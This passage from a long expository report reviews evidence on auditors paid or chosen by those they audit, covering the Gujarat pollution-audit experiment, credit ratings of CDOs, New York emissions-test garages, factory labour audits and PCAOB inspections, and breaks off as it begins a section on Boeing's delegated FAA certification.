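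When the same firm audited both groups, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it, a slightly larger gap than across all firms. So recruiting better firms can't explain the result. Nor can extra income making auditors more scrupulous in general, since that would have affected a firm's reports on all of its clients.

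This comparison is a little weaker than it appears because an audit firm can employ several teams, and a manager could have sent the careful one to the plants where a backcheck might follow. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with backchecks at the same plants, the most direct test of honesty, the gap was 0.15 standard deviations with a wide margin of error (p = 0.12). But a firm that sends its careful team only where someone may check is still responding to incentives, and a regulator would welcome the result.

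### Why nobody knows which change mattered

The 233 plants in the treatment group got all the changes together, because the researchers had too few plants (473) to test each change separately and doubted that some would work alone. In terms of the shading inequality, assignment lowers what an auditor gains from a favorable report, and backchecks raise what it risks. The role of the flat fee is less obvious. The researchers estimated that honest measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old way of working, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old price. The fee made honest work affordable, but on average an auditor who kept the fee and invented the readings would have earned more, at least until it was caught.

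The evidence on the other changes is only suggestive. The pollution that auditors reported at the 233 plants fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as accuracy pay began. But all the auditors began receiving accuracy pay at the same time, so anything else that changed that January could have caused the rise. For example, before the bonus started, the researchers showed each auditor how the formula scored its first-year readings, and learning that their accuracy was being scored may have mattered to auditors as much as the money.

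The evidence on backchecks comes from the plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect them. When the colleges began backchecks there late in the second year, audit firms that had recently had a client checked began to report more accurately at those plants. At the 233 plants, where auditors were already familiar with backchecks, another one made no difference. This suggests that fear of a recheck improves accuracy to some extent by itself, though Duflo and colleagues call the result tentative.

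The experiment doesn't show whether assignment without backchecks would have achieved most of the gain or hardly any, which turned out to matter in Gujarat. A government that can afford only half of the reform therefore has little evidence to guide it.

### More inspections and regulatory discretion

The other Gujarat experiment increased government inspections and did not change the audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

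The extra visits probably went to the wrong plants. They were assigned at random, and they found fewer of the extreme violators that the board punishes than the visits it chose for itself. Regulatory discretion is an agency's freedom to decide whom to inspect, how often, and what to do about a violation. Under the board's discretion, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. As an invented example, suppose that 10 in 100 plants are extreme violators, but one in three of the plants the board suspects is. Visits to suspected plants would then find an extreme violator one time in three on average, compared with one time in ten for random visits.

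To separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of losing discretion, Duflo and colleagues modeled a regulator that has a rough idea of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They estimate that an inspection assigned by the board reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from simulations that assume the board wants to reduce pollution. They also found that the board had poor information about plants, so even its targeted visits often went to the wrong ones.

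These findings fit poorly with the usual advice on capture, which is to limit discretion because an inspector who can choose where to go can avoid a friend's factory. In Gujarat, the board appears to have used its discretion to target the worst polluters, which a captured agency would not be expected to do. Assigning auditors by lottery worked well because the board had no useful knowledge about which auditor suited which plant, but choosing plants to inspect by lottery ignored what it knew about them. A less trustworthy agency might compromise by choosing a minority of its inspections at random. It would lose some efficiency, but those visits would reach plants that inspectors had reasons to avoid.

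### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested the effect of more government auditing in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that their project would be audited and that the results would be read out at an open village meeting.

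Olken made his own estimate of theft by comparing each village's accounts with an estimate of what its road had actually cost. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The gap between the accounts and this estimate, called "missing" spending, averaged about a quarter of the cost. Olken had also built short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during construction.

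Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, a solid gain. The villages had not chosen the auditors, who worked for the state. But most of the losses continued, even though every village in this group expected an audit. The auditors mostly found paperwork faults, so being audited did not guarantee punishment. Officials also adapted by giving more of their relatives jobs on the projects, which an audit of materials and receipts doesn't detect.

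Olken also tested monitoring by the affected public, the remedy that Ayres and Braithwaite favoured. In some villages he had hundreds of invitations to the accountability meetings handed out, and in some of those he added anonymous comment forms. On average this had little effect on missing spending. It helped only where villagers had a personal stake in speaking up and local elites could not take over the process. Villagers can detect missing wages much more easily than missing gravel under a road.

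### Paying tax officials by results in Pakistan

Accuracy pay seems to have helped in Gujarat. Another approach is to pay inspectors more when they find more. *Tax Farming Redux*, a 2016 study by Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Olken, tested a version of this on property tax in the Pakistani province of Punjab. The study randomly assigned 482 local tax units to a control group or one of three bonus schemes. One scheme rewarded revenue alone, while the other two also considered factors such as accurate assessments and taxpayers' satisfaction.

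After two years, revenue was about 10% higher in units with bonuses than in the control group, and about 14% higher where the bonus depended on revenue alone. The broader schemes raised less money and did hardly any better on accuracy or satisfaction. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that officials began to tax at their true value. Most owners in the bonus areas paid no more tax than before, but they reported paying higher bribes.

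A bonus for collecting tax can raise the bribe an official demands. Suppose a house owes 10,000 rupees in tax that nobody collects, and the official accepts 1,000 to leave things alone. If the government then offers a 30% commission, taxing the house would earn the official 3,000, so a bribe of 1,000 is no longer enough. The owner can offer 5,000 instead, which leaves both better off than an honest assessment would. The treasury gains only when they fail to agree, which fits a result in which a few owners paid much more tax and the rest paid larger bribes. In Kofman and Lawarree's model of auditing, a higher stake also raises the bribe.

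The tax officials earned more for collecting, and nobody independently remeasured each house to see what it owed. The Gujarat auditors instead earned more when their readings matched a second reading that neither they nor the plant controlled, so a plant would have had to bribe two parties to file a false report safely. But the Gujarat experiment compared readings, not payments, so some of the 233 plants may have paid more for the false reports that remained.

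### Auditors who believe their own reports

These experiments all changed the rewards for people most of whom presumably knew what they were doing. An auditor who reports a reading of 140 for a chimney that nobody sampled knows the figure is false. But many audits call for an opinion, and a client's interest can influence an opinion without the auditor noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

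*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on 139 working auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as whether to count certain revenue now or later. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in it. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

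The eight-point difference is notable because the prompt was only a line of text, with no real client, no fee at stake and no need to defend the answer to anyone. The auditors were also on their guard. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice. However, the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). A second measure, the values the auditors themselves would have assigned, leaned the same way, but the paper reports a test statistic and a p-value for it that don't match, so it is hard to say how much weight to give it.

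Two further experiments, with paid volunteers instead of auditors, tested whether people believe their own slanted judgments. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents first valued the company publicly, with a reason to favour their own side. They then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was close to the figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Agents who had knowingly slanted their public valuation could therefore correct it in private. Moore and colleagues found that the private valuations remained biased like the public ones, and concluded that people believed what they had said. The $3 reward was a weak incentive, and professionals who could lose their licences might try harder, but they would have to suspect a bias before trying to correct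 it.

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest because it costs little and lets the reader decide. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it, in work summarised by Decision Science News. People estimated the value of coins in a jar they could see only briefly, with advice from someone who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Telling the estimators about this made their estimates worse. The advisers inflated their advice further, partly because they seemed to feel that the warning justified exaggeration, and the estimators did not discount it enough to compensate. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a summary of such research, links the insufficient discounting to anchoring, in which a number people have heard influences their judgment even if they know it is unreliable.

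The coin-jar task is very different from an audit, and an experienced regulator who reads hundreds of reports may learn how much to discount them. The Gujarat board had in effect discounted its reports completely by ignoring them all, which protected it from false reports but also meant it missed the true ones.

Assigning auditors to clients and backchecking their work can help even when their bias is sincere, but a backcheck needs a second measurement to compare with the first. On matters of judgment there may be no such measurement, and a second auditor from the same kind of firm may share the bias.

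### Where the Gujarat result may not transfer

Pollution is unusually easy to recheck. The law set a limit in milligrams, standard equipment measured emissions, and a second team could remeasure the same chimney ten days later. Because readings still vary from day to day, the researchers judged auditors on averages over many plants and pollutants. No comparable recheck exists for the value of a bank's loans or the kindness of a nursing home's staff, and it is doubtful that one exists for outside tests of AI models, since these often have no agreed limit to test against.

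The scheme also needed a supply of interchangeable auditors. The researchers invited every auditor certified for this class of plant, and more volunteered each year than they could use. An auditor can learn a textile dye works in a day but needs far longer to learn a multinational company's books, so Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments at such companies might have to last several years. That would give auditors time to grow close to their clients, though the clients still could not dismiss them.

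Accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour because plants expected penalties. In the year before the study, the board had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten. If a regulator does not act on the reports it receives, better audits would probably make those reports more accurate without changing how plants behave.

The regulator's consent is the hardest condition to reproduce. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that Rohini Pande, one of the researchers, attributes the partnership's success to the Gujarat authorities, who recognised the problem and chose to test reforms before adopting them or scrapping the scheme. Experiments of this kind take place in agencies where at least some senior officials want honest reports. An agency that served the polluters would not have invited the researchers in, yet those are the agencies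 where evidence on the reform would be most useful. The trial also lasted only two years, and with more time plants and auditors might have found ways to influence the backcheckers.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012. Because the High Court had created the audits, it also had to approve any change, which took until 2015. New guidelines of 23 January 2015 provided for random assignment and, as 3ie reported at the time, for double-checking the auditors' work. From March, software assigned an auditor to each plant across the state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, this meant that neither auditors nor officials could influence the match. Plants pay a fixed price.

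The board did not adopt the backchecks. In 2019, 3ie found that the board's officials were still reading the reports themselves and that nobody was remeasuring pollution on site. A former official said the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. None of the officials gave a reason for leaving out backchecks, though 3ie suspected a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Accuracy pay depends on backchecks, so it could not continue without them.

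Gujarat has kept assigning auditors at random. A board order of April 2020, reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), delayed that year's audits because of the pandemic but still allotted auditors "through randomization". It is less clear whether the reports are honest. India's Comptroller and Auditor General, which audits government bodies, examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and published the results in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a report dated May 2022. Only six reports calculated the plant's total air pollution load, and five of those got it wrong by mixing units. Readings in the audits did not match those from the board's own inspections or from continuous monitors in the chimneys. The board had not taken up the missing data with the auditors, and the public could not see the reports.

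These findings don't show that auditors went back to shading their readings. The CAG looked at power stations, refineries and other large plants, while the experiment covered small textile works, and two honest measurements on different days can differ. But backchecks are meant to detect mismatches between an audit and a second source, and no one in Gujarat was following these up. The board had little capacity to do so. Between 2008 and 2020 the number of permits it had issued rose from about 21,000 to more than 73,000, and in 2018 the state cut the board's posts from 728 to 505.

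Odisha and Andhra Pradesh both considered versions of Gujarat's reform, but 3ie found that neither had changed its system by 2019. Neither state had a court order or an established body of auditors, and plants there could continue to certify their own compliance once a year. In a circular, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) offered to exempt medium-risk plants from routine inspection if they submitted an annual audit, with the board choosing the auditor at random and paying the fee. This would have replaced inspectors with audits, whereas Gujarat used audits in addition to inspectors.

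In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules for environmental auditing. Only registered auditors may conduct the audits, and they are assigned at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service candidates. Unlike the audits Odisha proposed, these will supplement government inspections rather than replace them, according to the *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025). Legal scholars writing in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* worried that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency would undermine the auditors' credibility. The National Productivity Council, the agency in charge, has since withdrawn draft guidelines on certifying auditors that it accidentally put online while testing its website. Its undated *Corrigendum* asks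 everyone to disregard them and wait for the final version.

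## Track records of auditors chosen and paid by their clients

Researchers in Gujarat could tell how far auditors had skewed their reports because the same chimneys were measured again. Few working audit markets have such repeat measurements, so economists compare the reports that similar clients received before and after the payer changed, or in places where auditors face different levels of competition or supervision. The main studies concern credit ratings, vehicle emissions tests, factory labour audits and company accounts. They cover millions of decisions by auditors with real income at stake, far more than any experiment, but researchers have to infer the auditors' accuracy from indirect evidence.

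### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating grades the risk that a borrower won't repay, with AAA as the top grade. Rating agencies once sold their grades to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, so for four years both agencies graded the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average rise was equivalent to moving about one bond in five up a full rating category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer about $51,000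 a year, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

In the version published in 2012, Jiang and colleagues find that once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency had most to earn or the issuer most to gain. Issuers who pay may also share more information, which would let an agency grade them with more confidence, but this pattern is hard to explain by better information alone. The comparison shows that S&P gave higher ratings once issuers paid, but not which of its two standards was more accurate.

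### How much of a debt pool counted as AAA

Ratings mattered even more for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were central to the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and sells notes against it in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the loans are mediocre. The bank that arranges the deal wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on it.

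*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one large rating agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare the AAA share that the agency's model allowed with the share it granted. The agency granted more than its model allowed in 84% of cases, and the average addition was 12.1% of the CDO. Among the fifth of deals that did worst in the model, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%. Among the fifth that did best, the share was about 85% and the agency added almost nothing.

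Griffin and Tang tested factors that might justify departing from a model, such as an experienced CDO manager or insurance that the model ignores, and found that they did not explain the additions. CDOs with larger additions also suffered worse downgrades by July 2009, whereas additions based on better information should have led to fewer downgrades.

The agency also departed from its published limit on the default risk of AAA tranches. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs completed before April 2007 met this standard, and over 90% met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. From about April 2007, most new deals met the AAA standard exactly. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and standards throughout, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, several grades lower, and the 916 deals would have been worth $86 billion less. They add in the 2012 version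 that the agency's adjustments led to increasingly large AAA tranches.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of the same rating agency that had different financial incentives. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards. Changes in the loans, the time between the two reports and the market's collapse in 2007 didn't explain the difference. The deals on which the ratings department had been more generous were more likely to be downgraded later.

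### Shopping or catering

Issuers can get inflated ratings by shopping among agencies, even when the agencies are honest. Agencies can also relax their own judgement to win business, which economists call catering. Requiring issuers to disclose every rating they requested would help mainly against shopping.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, used CDOs to test whether issuers shopped for the most favorable ratings or agencies catered to issuers by loosening their standards. If issuers were shopping, deals approved by two agencies should be safer than deals approved by one. Investors seem to have believed this, since they accepted lower returns on AAA tranches with two ratings. But those tranches defaulted more often than tranches rated only by Moody's or only by S&P.

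For 716 CDOs, the researchers also had the detailed assumptions behind both agencies' ratings. The agencies' estimates of how likely the loans were to default differed by 30% on average, and their assumptions about how far defaults would occur together differed by 57%. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% by value. If Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P made its AAA tranche about 7% larger than its own model allowed. Moody's also adjusted towards S&P, by about 3.5%. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, so the agencies were probably not just learning from each other's better judgement.

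Bankers could openly threaten to take their business to another rating agency. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse just one especially questionable deal. The banker then got the two AAA ratings he wanted from another agency.

The evidence outside CDOs is more mixed. Griffin and colleagues cite one study that found that the growth of a third agency, Fitch, lowered the quality of Moody's and S&P's corporate ratings, and another that found some ratings shopping for corporate bonds near the line between investment grade and junk. Among asset-backed securities, which are also built from pools of loans, those with a single rating had more downgrades, as would be expected if issuers shopped for ratings. However, the data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

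The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends client-paid ratings, arguing that they give investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. This shows that the agencies ranked securities in a sensible order, but not that the grades were right, because an agency that moved every security up by two grades would keep the same order. The order is enough for an investor comparing two CDOs, but a bank deciding how much capital to hold against an AAA tranche needs the grade itself to be right.

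### Emissions tests and the garage next door

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages earn far more when satisfied owners return for repairs and servicing, which cost an estimated $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. An owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

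*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. For each extra rival within 0.2 miles, a garage's pass rate rose by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, this amounts to passing one more of every hundred cars that should have failed, in addition to any leniency that garages show without a rival nearby. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that testers fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

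Garages in busy areas might see better cars, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. They also used a change in the testing rules as a sharper check. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer just before the test, but this also resets a set of indicators that need many miles of driving to become ready again. The state allowed two unready indicators on cars up to model year 2000 but only one on newer cars, so erasing codes worked much better on the older ones. An extra rival garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on the newer ones, a pattern that better cars or better repairs would not easily produce.

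Competition raised pass rates only where customers might take their business elsewhere. The number of nearby rivals made no difference at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a utility. Competition also didn't raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less often. Garages in their first year of testing responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established ones did. But when they had no rivals nearby, new garages were slightly stricter than established ones, which suggests that they bent the rules to win customers and were not generally more willing to cheat.

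Bribes to individual testers were rare, and most testers earned an hourly wage. Earlier research found that testers who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. The leniency therefore seems to come from the garages rather than from dishonest individuals, so replacing a few testers would probably change little.

A stricter emissions limit can give garages more to gain by cheating. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when emissions standards were tightened, over half the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. The number of results also dropped suddenly just beyond the limit. Some owners may have repaired their cars in time, but the pattern resembles the one in Gujarat, where auditors' readings bunched just inside the limit.

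### Which factory auditors report fewer violations

Clothing and electronics brands often hire auditing companies to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, including hours, pay, child labour and fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories don't affect the results.

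Audits recorded 6.5 violations on average, and 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and the auditing company picked its own staff, mostly by language and availability. The factories had much less choice of auditor than Gujarat plants or bond issuers, so the gap suggests that payment alone has some influence. The gap may be smaller than in other markets because the auditing company also had to keep the brands happy.

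Audit teams with a member who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, or 0.3 fewer per audit. Returning auditors may look again for the problems they already know about, or become friendly with the managers. Short and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. They did account for violations tending to fall from one audit to the next, so the 4% isn't just due to factories improving.

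Training seems to have helped more than general education. Each extra course in auditing skills taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more recorded violations, or about one more for every seven courses. A master's degree made no clear difference. Auditors also recorded more violations as they gained experience, but each additional year added less. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. One possible reason, based on interviews, is that most of the workers were women and talked more openly to female auditors.

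A brand that wants fuller reports could pay for the audits itself and insist on trained, mixed teams with new members. Yet managers at the auditing companies said few brands tried to influence who was on the team, and some liked sending the same people back because it was quicker. Auditors reported only slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, and the difference could have been chance.

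### Inspecting the accountants

In 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board inspects accounting firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and others at least every three years. It re-examines a sample of each firm's audits and publishes a report on the firm.

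Comparing audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the effect of inspection, because the law that introduced it also changed much else. But some foreign governments refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect their accounting firms, even those auditing companies listed in America. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious flaws in clients' financial controls, and they allowed less manipulation of reported profits. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began, and the gap appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

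Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) may also benefit companies that the board has no authority over. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign audit firms' clients in 55 countries, none of them listed in the United States. A firm's first PCAOB inspection improved its audits of these clients by more than the threat of inspection had. This is some evidence that inspection changes how a firm works in general, not only on the audits it expects to be inspected. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* also cites research that found investors more confident in accounts where the board could inspect the auditor.

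One argument against relying on inspections is that clients can still dismiss their auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, say that correcting faults can raise an auditor's fees and lead to more adverse opinions, both of which make dismissal more likely. They also point out that the PCAOB doesn't pick audits at random, so fixing the faults it finds may not improve the rest of a firm's work.

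Another problem is that the board itself may become more lenient, as recent results illustrate. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a former lawyer at the board, examines its reports on Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. Inspectors found that these four firms had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 26% of the audits inspected in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. Kramer calculates that chance is a very unlikely explanation, and that an overall rate of 14% to 17% would have been in line with earlier trends.

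Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board. The new chair and the chair's chief of staff came from Ernst & Young. Firms can privately challenge findings before publication, and one major law firm told them there had never been a better time to try. Kramer admits that his suspicion is speculative, because the process is confidential by law. The firms may simply have improved, as they had in the two previous years.

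The board's staff later reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms, according to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026). That can't settle the matter, because the doubt is about the board's own inspections. The board's choice of audits could also have affected the deficiency rate. It selects audits by risk, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*, and the rate would fall if it picked easier ones. A change in selection would also undermine Kramer's calculation of chance, which assumes comparable samples.

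In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms must employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). If adopted, the change would leave one fewer outsider to notice a decline in the firms or the board.

### Rotation and consulting

Two other common reforms leave the client paying but try to reduce its influence over the auditor. One limits how long an auditor can keep a client, and the other stops auditors from selling the client anything besides the audit.

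Rotation can apply to the individual or to the whole firm. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years, while EU law generally requires listed companies to change accounting firm after ten. A new partner can take a fresh look at the accounts, but the firm still risks losing the client over an unfavourable report. A compulsory change of firm reduces that pressure as the change approaches, because an auditor about to lose a client anyway has little reason to please it. Suppose the client in the earlier example, worth 60,000 in future profit, brings in 10,000 a year for six years. With one year left, shading a report protects an expected 5,000 and costs 10,000, so the auditor would lose money by doing it. With five years left, shading protects an expected 25,000 and is still profitable.

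The evidence for changing the individual auditor is stronger than the evidence for requiring a change of firm. The 4% gap in factory audits concerns individual auditors returning to a site. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings but didn't default less often than otherwise similar companies. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to mislead or pressure the agency. This suggests that long relationships make ratings less reliable, but these companies had chosen to stay, perhaps because they were happy with their ratings, so it doesn't show what would happen if the law forced everyone to change.

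Requiring plants to change auditors doesn't help if an auditor's next client also wants a favorable report. Gujarat's auditors could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and they still reported false readings. A new firm also has to learn the client's business. Factory auditors recorded more violations as they gained experience, though this was experience of auditing in general rather than of a particular site.

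Consulting makes a client more valuable to keep. If the client worth 60,000 also buys advice worth 90,000 in future profit, the auditor's expected gain from shading the report rises from 30,000 to 75,000. That exceeds the expected cost of 50,000 that made honest reporting more profitable in the earlier example with regular backchecks. The law that created the PCAOB therefore barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

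New York's garages, which sell repairs to the people whose cars they test, illustrate the risk when the extra business is worth far more than the audit. Short and colleagues also cite research in which auditors with lucrative opportunities to sell other services were more lax. But these studies don't test whether banning auditors from selling other services to their clients makes audits stricter. The American ban took effect alongside public inspection and tighter rotation, so improvements in company accounts after 2002 can't easily be credited to it. Even under a ban, the audit fee itself may be large enough to influence the auditor.

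### When reputation protects accuracy

Defenders of client-paid audits usually rely on DeAngelo's argument that an auditor won't risk its reputation to please one client. This holds only if whoever decides the auditor's income wants accurate reports, can tell when reports are wrong, and finds out before the gains are spent.

John Moody met those conditions fairly well in 1909, when he published a book grading American railway bonds. His readers were investors, who had no use for flattering grades, and no regulation required anyone to consult him. Even so, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found in *The Value of Ratings* that yields rose on bonds he graded lower than the market had implied. Investors valued his opinion even though he had based it mostly on public information.

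The rating agencies of the 2000s also had valuable reputations, and investors still accepted lower returns for a second AAA rating on a CDO. The errors became obvious only from mid-2007, years after some of the deals. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 2,000 downgrades of such securities in November 2007 alone. Over the whole crisis, there were more than 11,000 downgrades of securities with AAA ratings. Because Moody's and S&P had approved most of the same deals, investors who lost faith in one had no obviously more reliable rival to turn to.

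Delay weakens the threat of exposure even if exposure is certain to be costly. In the earlier example with regular backchecks, an expected penalty of 50,000 outweighed a gain of 30,000 from shading. If the penalty comes eight years later, an auditor who discounts the future at 10% a year values it at about 23,000, which is less than the gain. The partner or analyst who made the decision may also have left by then, after collecting several years of bonuses.

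Small or rare penalties also encourage leniency. New York, which had more than 10,000 garages, carried out nearly 7,000 checks on them in 2010. Those checks and customers' complaints led to 66 revoked licences and 109 suspensions. Before the financial crisis, strictness often cost a rating agency more than leniency did. A banker who disliked a preliminary rating could pay a small fee to break the contract, keep the rating secret and go to a competitor. Losing clients can destroy even a large auditor, as it did Arthur Andersen, but by then investors had already been harmed.

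Investors sometimes discount a doubtful report. Mählmann found that they demanded higher yields on bonds from companies with long ties to their rating agency, which investors could observe. They did not demand higher yields on CDOs where the agencies had departed furthest from their models, which Griffin and colleagues could see only from detailed data on the ratings. If investors responded differently because only the ties were visible to them, rules that make auditors publish their methods and exceptions would make reputation more effective, at least among readers who can understand them.

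A reputation for leniency brings business to a garage that tests vehicle emissions, as it does to any auditor whose clients only need to pass. The people who breathe the exhaust aren't customers, so they can't reward a strict garage. Bigger or older firms won't solve this problem, and neither will more competition.

### What accurate reports have in common

Auditors in these markets reported more problems when the people paying wanted to hear about them. Having someone other than the client pay isn't enough to prevent bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they also benefit from generous ratings. A regulator that relies on ratings can therefore create demand for inflated ones whether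 issuers or investors pay.

Dependence on the client also mattered less where the client couldn't easily leave, as with the fleet garages, and where an outsider could reopen the auditor's files. Training and new team members were associated with slightly fuller reports in factory audits. These associations come from different industries, so they don't show how well one condition would make up for the lack of another. Public inspection of accounting firms shows at most that a second check can improve audits that clients still pay for.

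None of these studies directly measured whether the auditors' judgments were correct. A longer list of violations may mean that the auditor was more thorough or that they reported more trivial problems. Studies that treat warnings of possible failure as a sign of good auditing also give credit for warnings about healthy companies, at least until it is clear that the company survived. Nobody retested the 28 million cars to check the original results. For credit ratings, defaults come closest to a direct check, but they arrive late, and most of the evidence on CDOs comes from a single crash in which many other things went wrong.

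These comparisons also measure only the difference between groups of auditors, so they miss any errors the groups share. The 8% gap between factory audits that suppliers paid for and those that brands paid for would be the same whether the stricter auditors had missed a tenth of the violations or half.

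## Case histories of certifiers that failed and inspectors that held up

A disaster inquiry, unlike studies of audit markets, can sometimes establish what an inspector knew before signing a particular approval and who wanted it signed.

### Boeing engineers who certified for the FAA

Aircraft makers in the United States must show that a new design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must confirm it. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this work. Under a programme fully in place by 2009, Boeing appointed about 1,500 of its own engineers as "authorised representatives" to approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid and supervised them. Before that, the FAA had appointed such engineers individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. The new programme put Boeing managers between the engineers and the FAA, partly to reduce questions to the agency's specialists.

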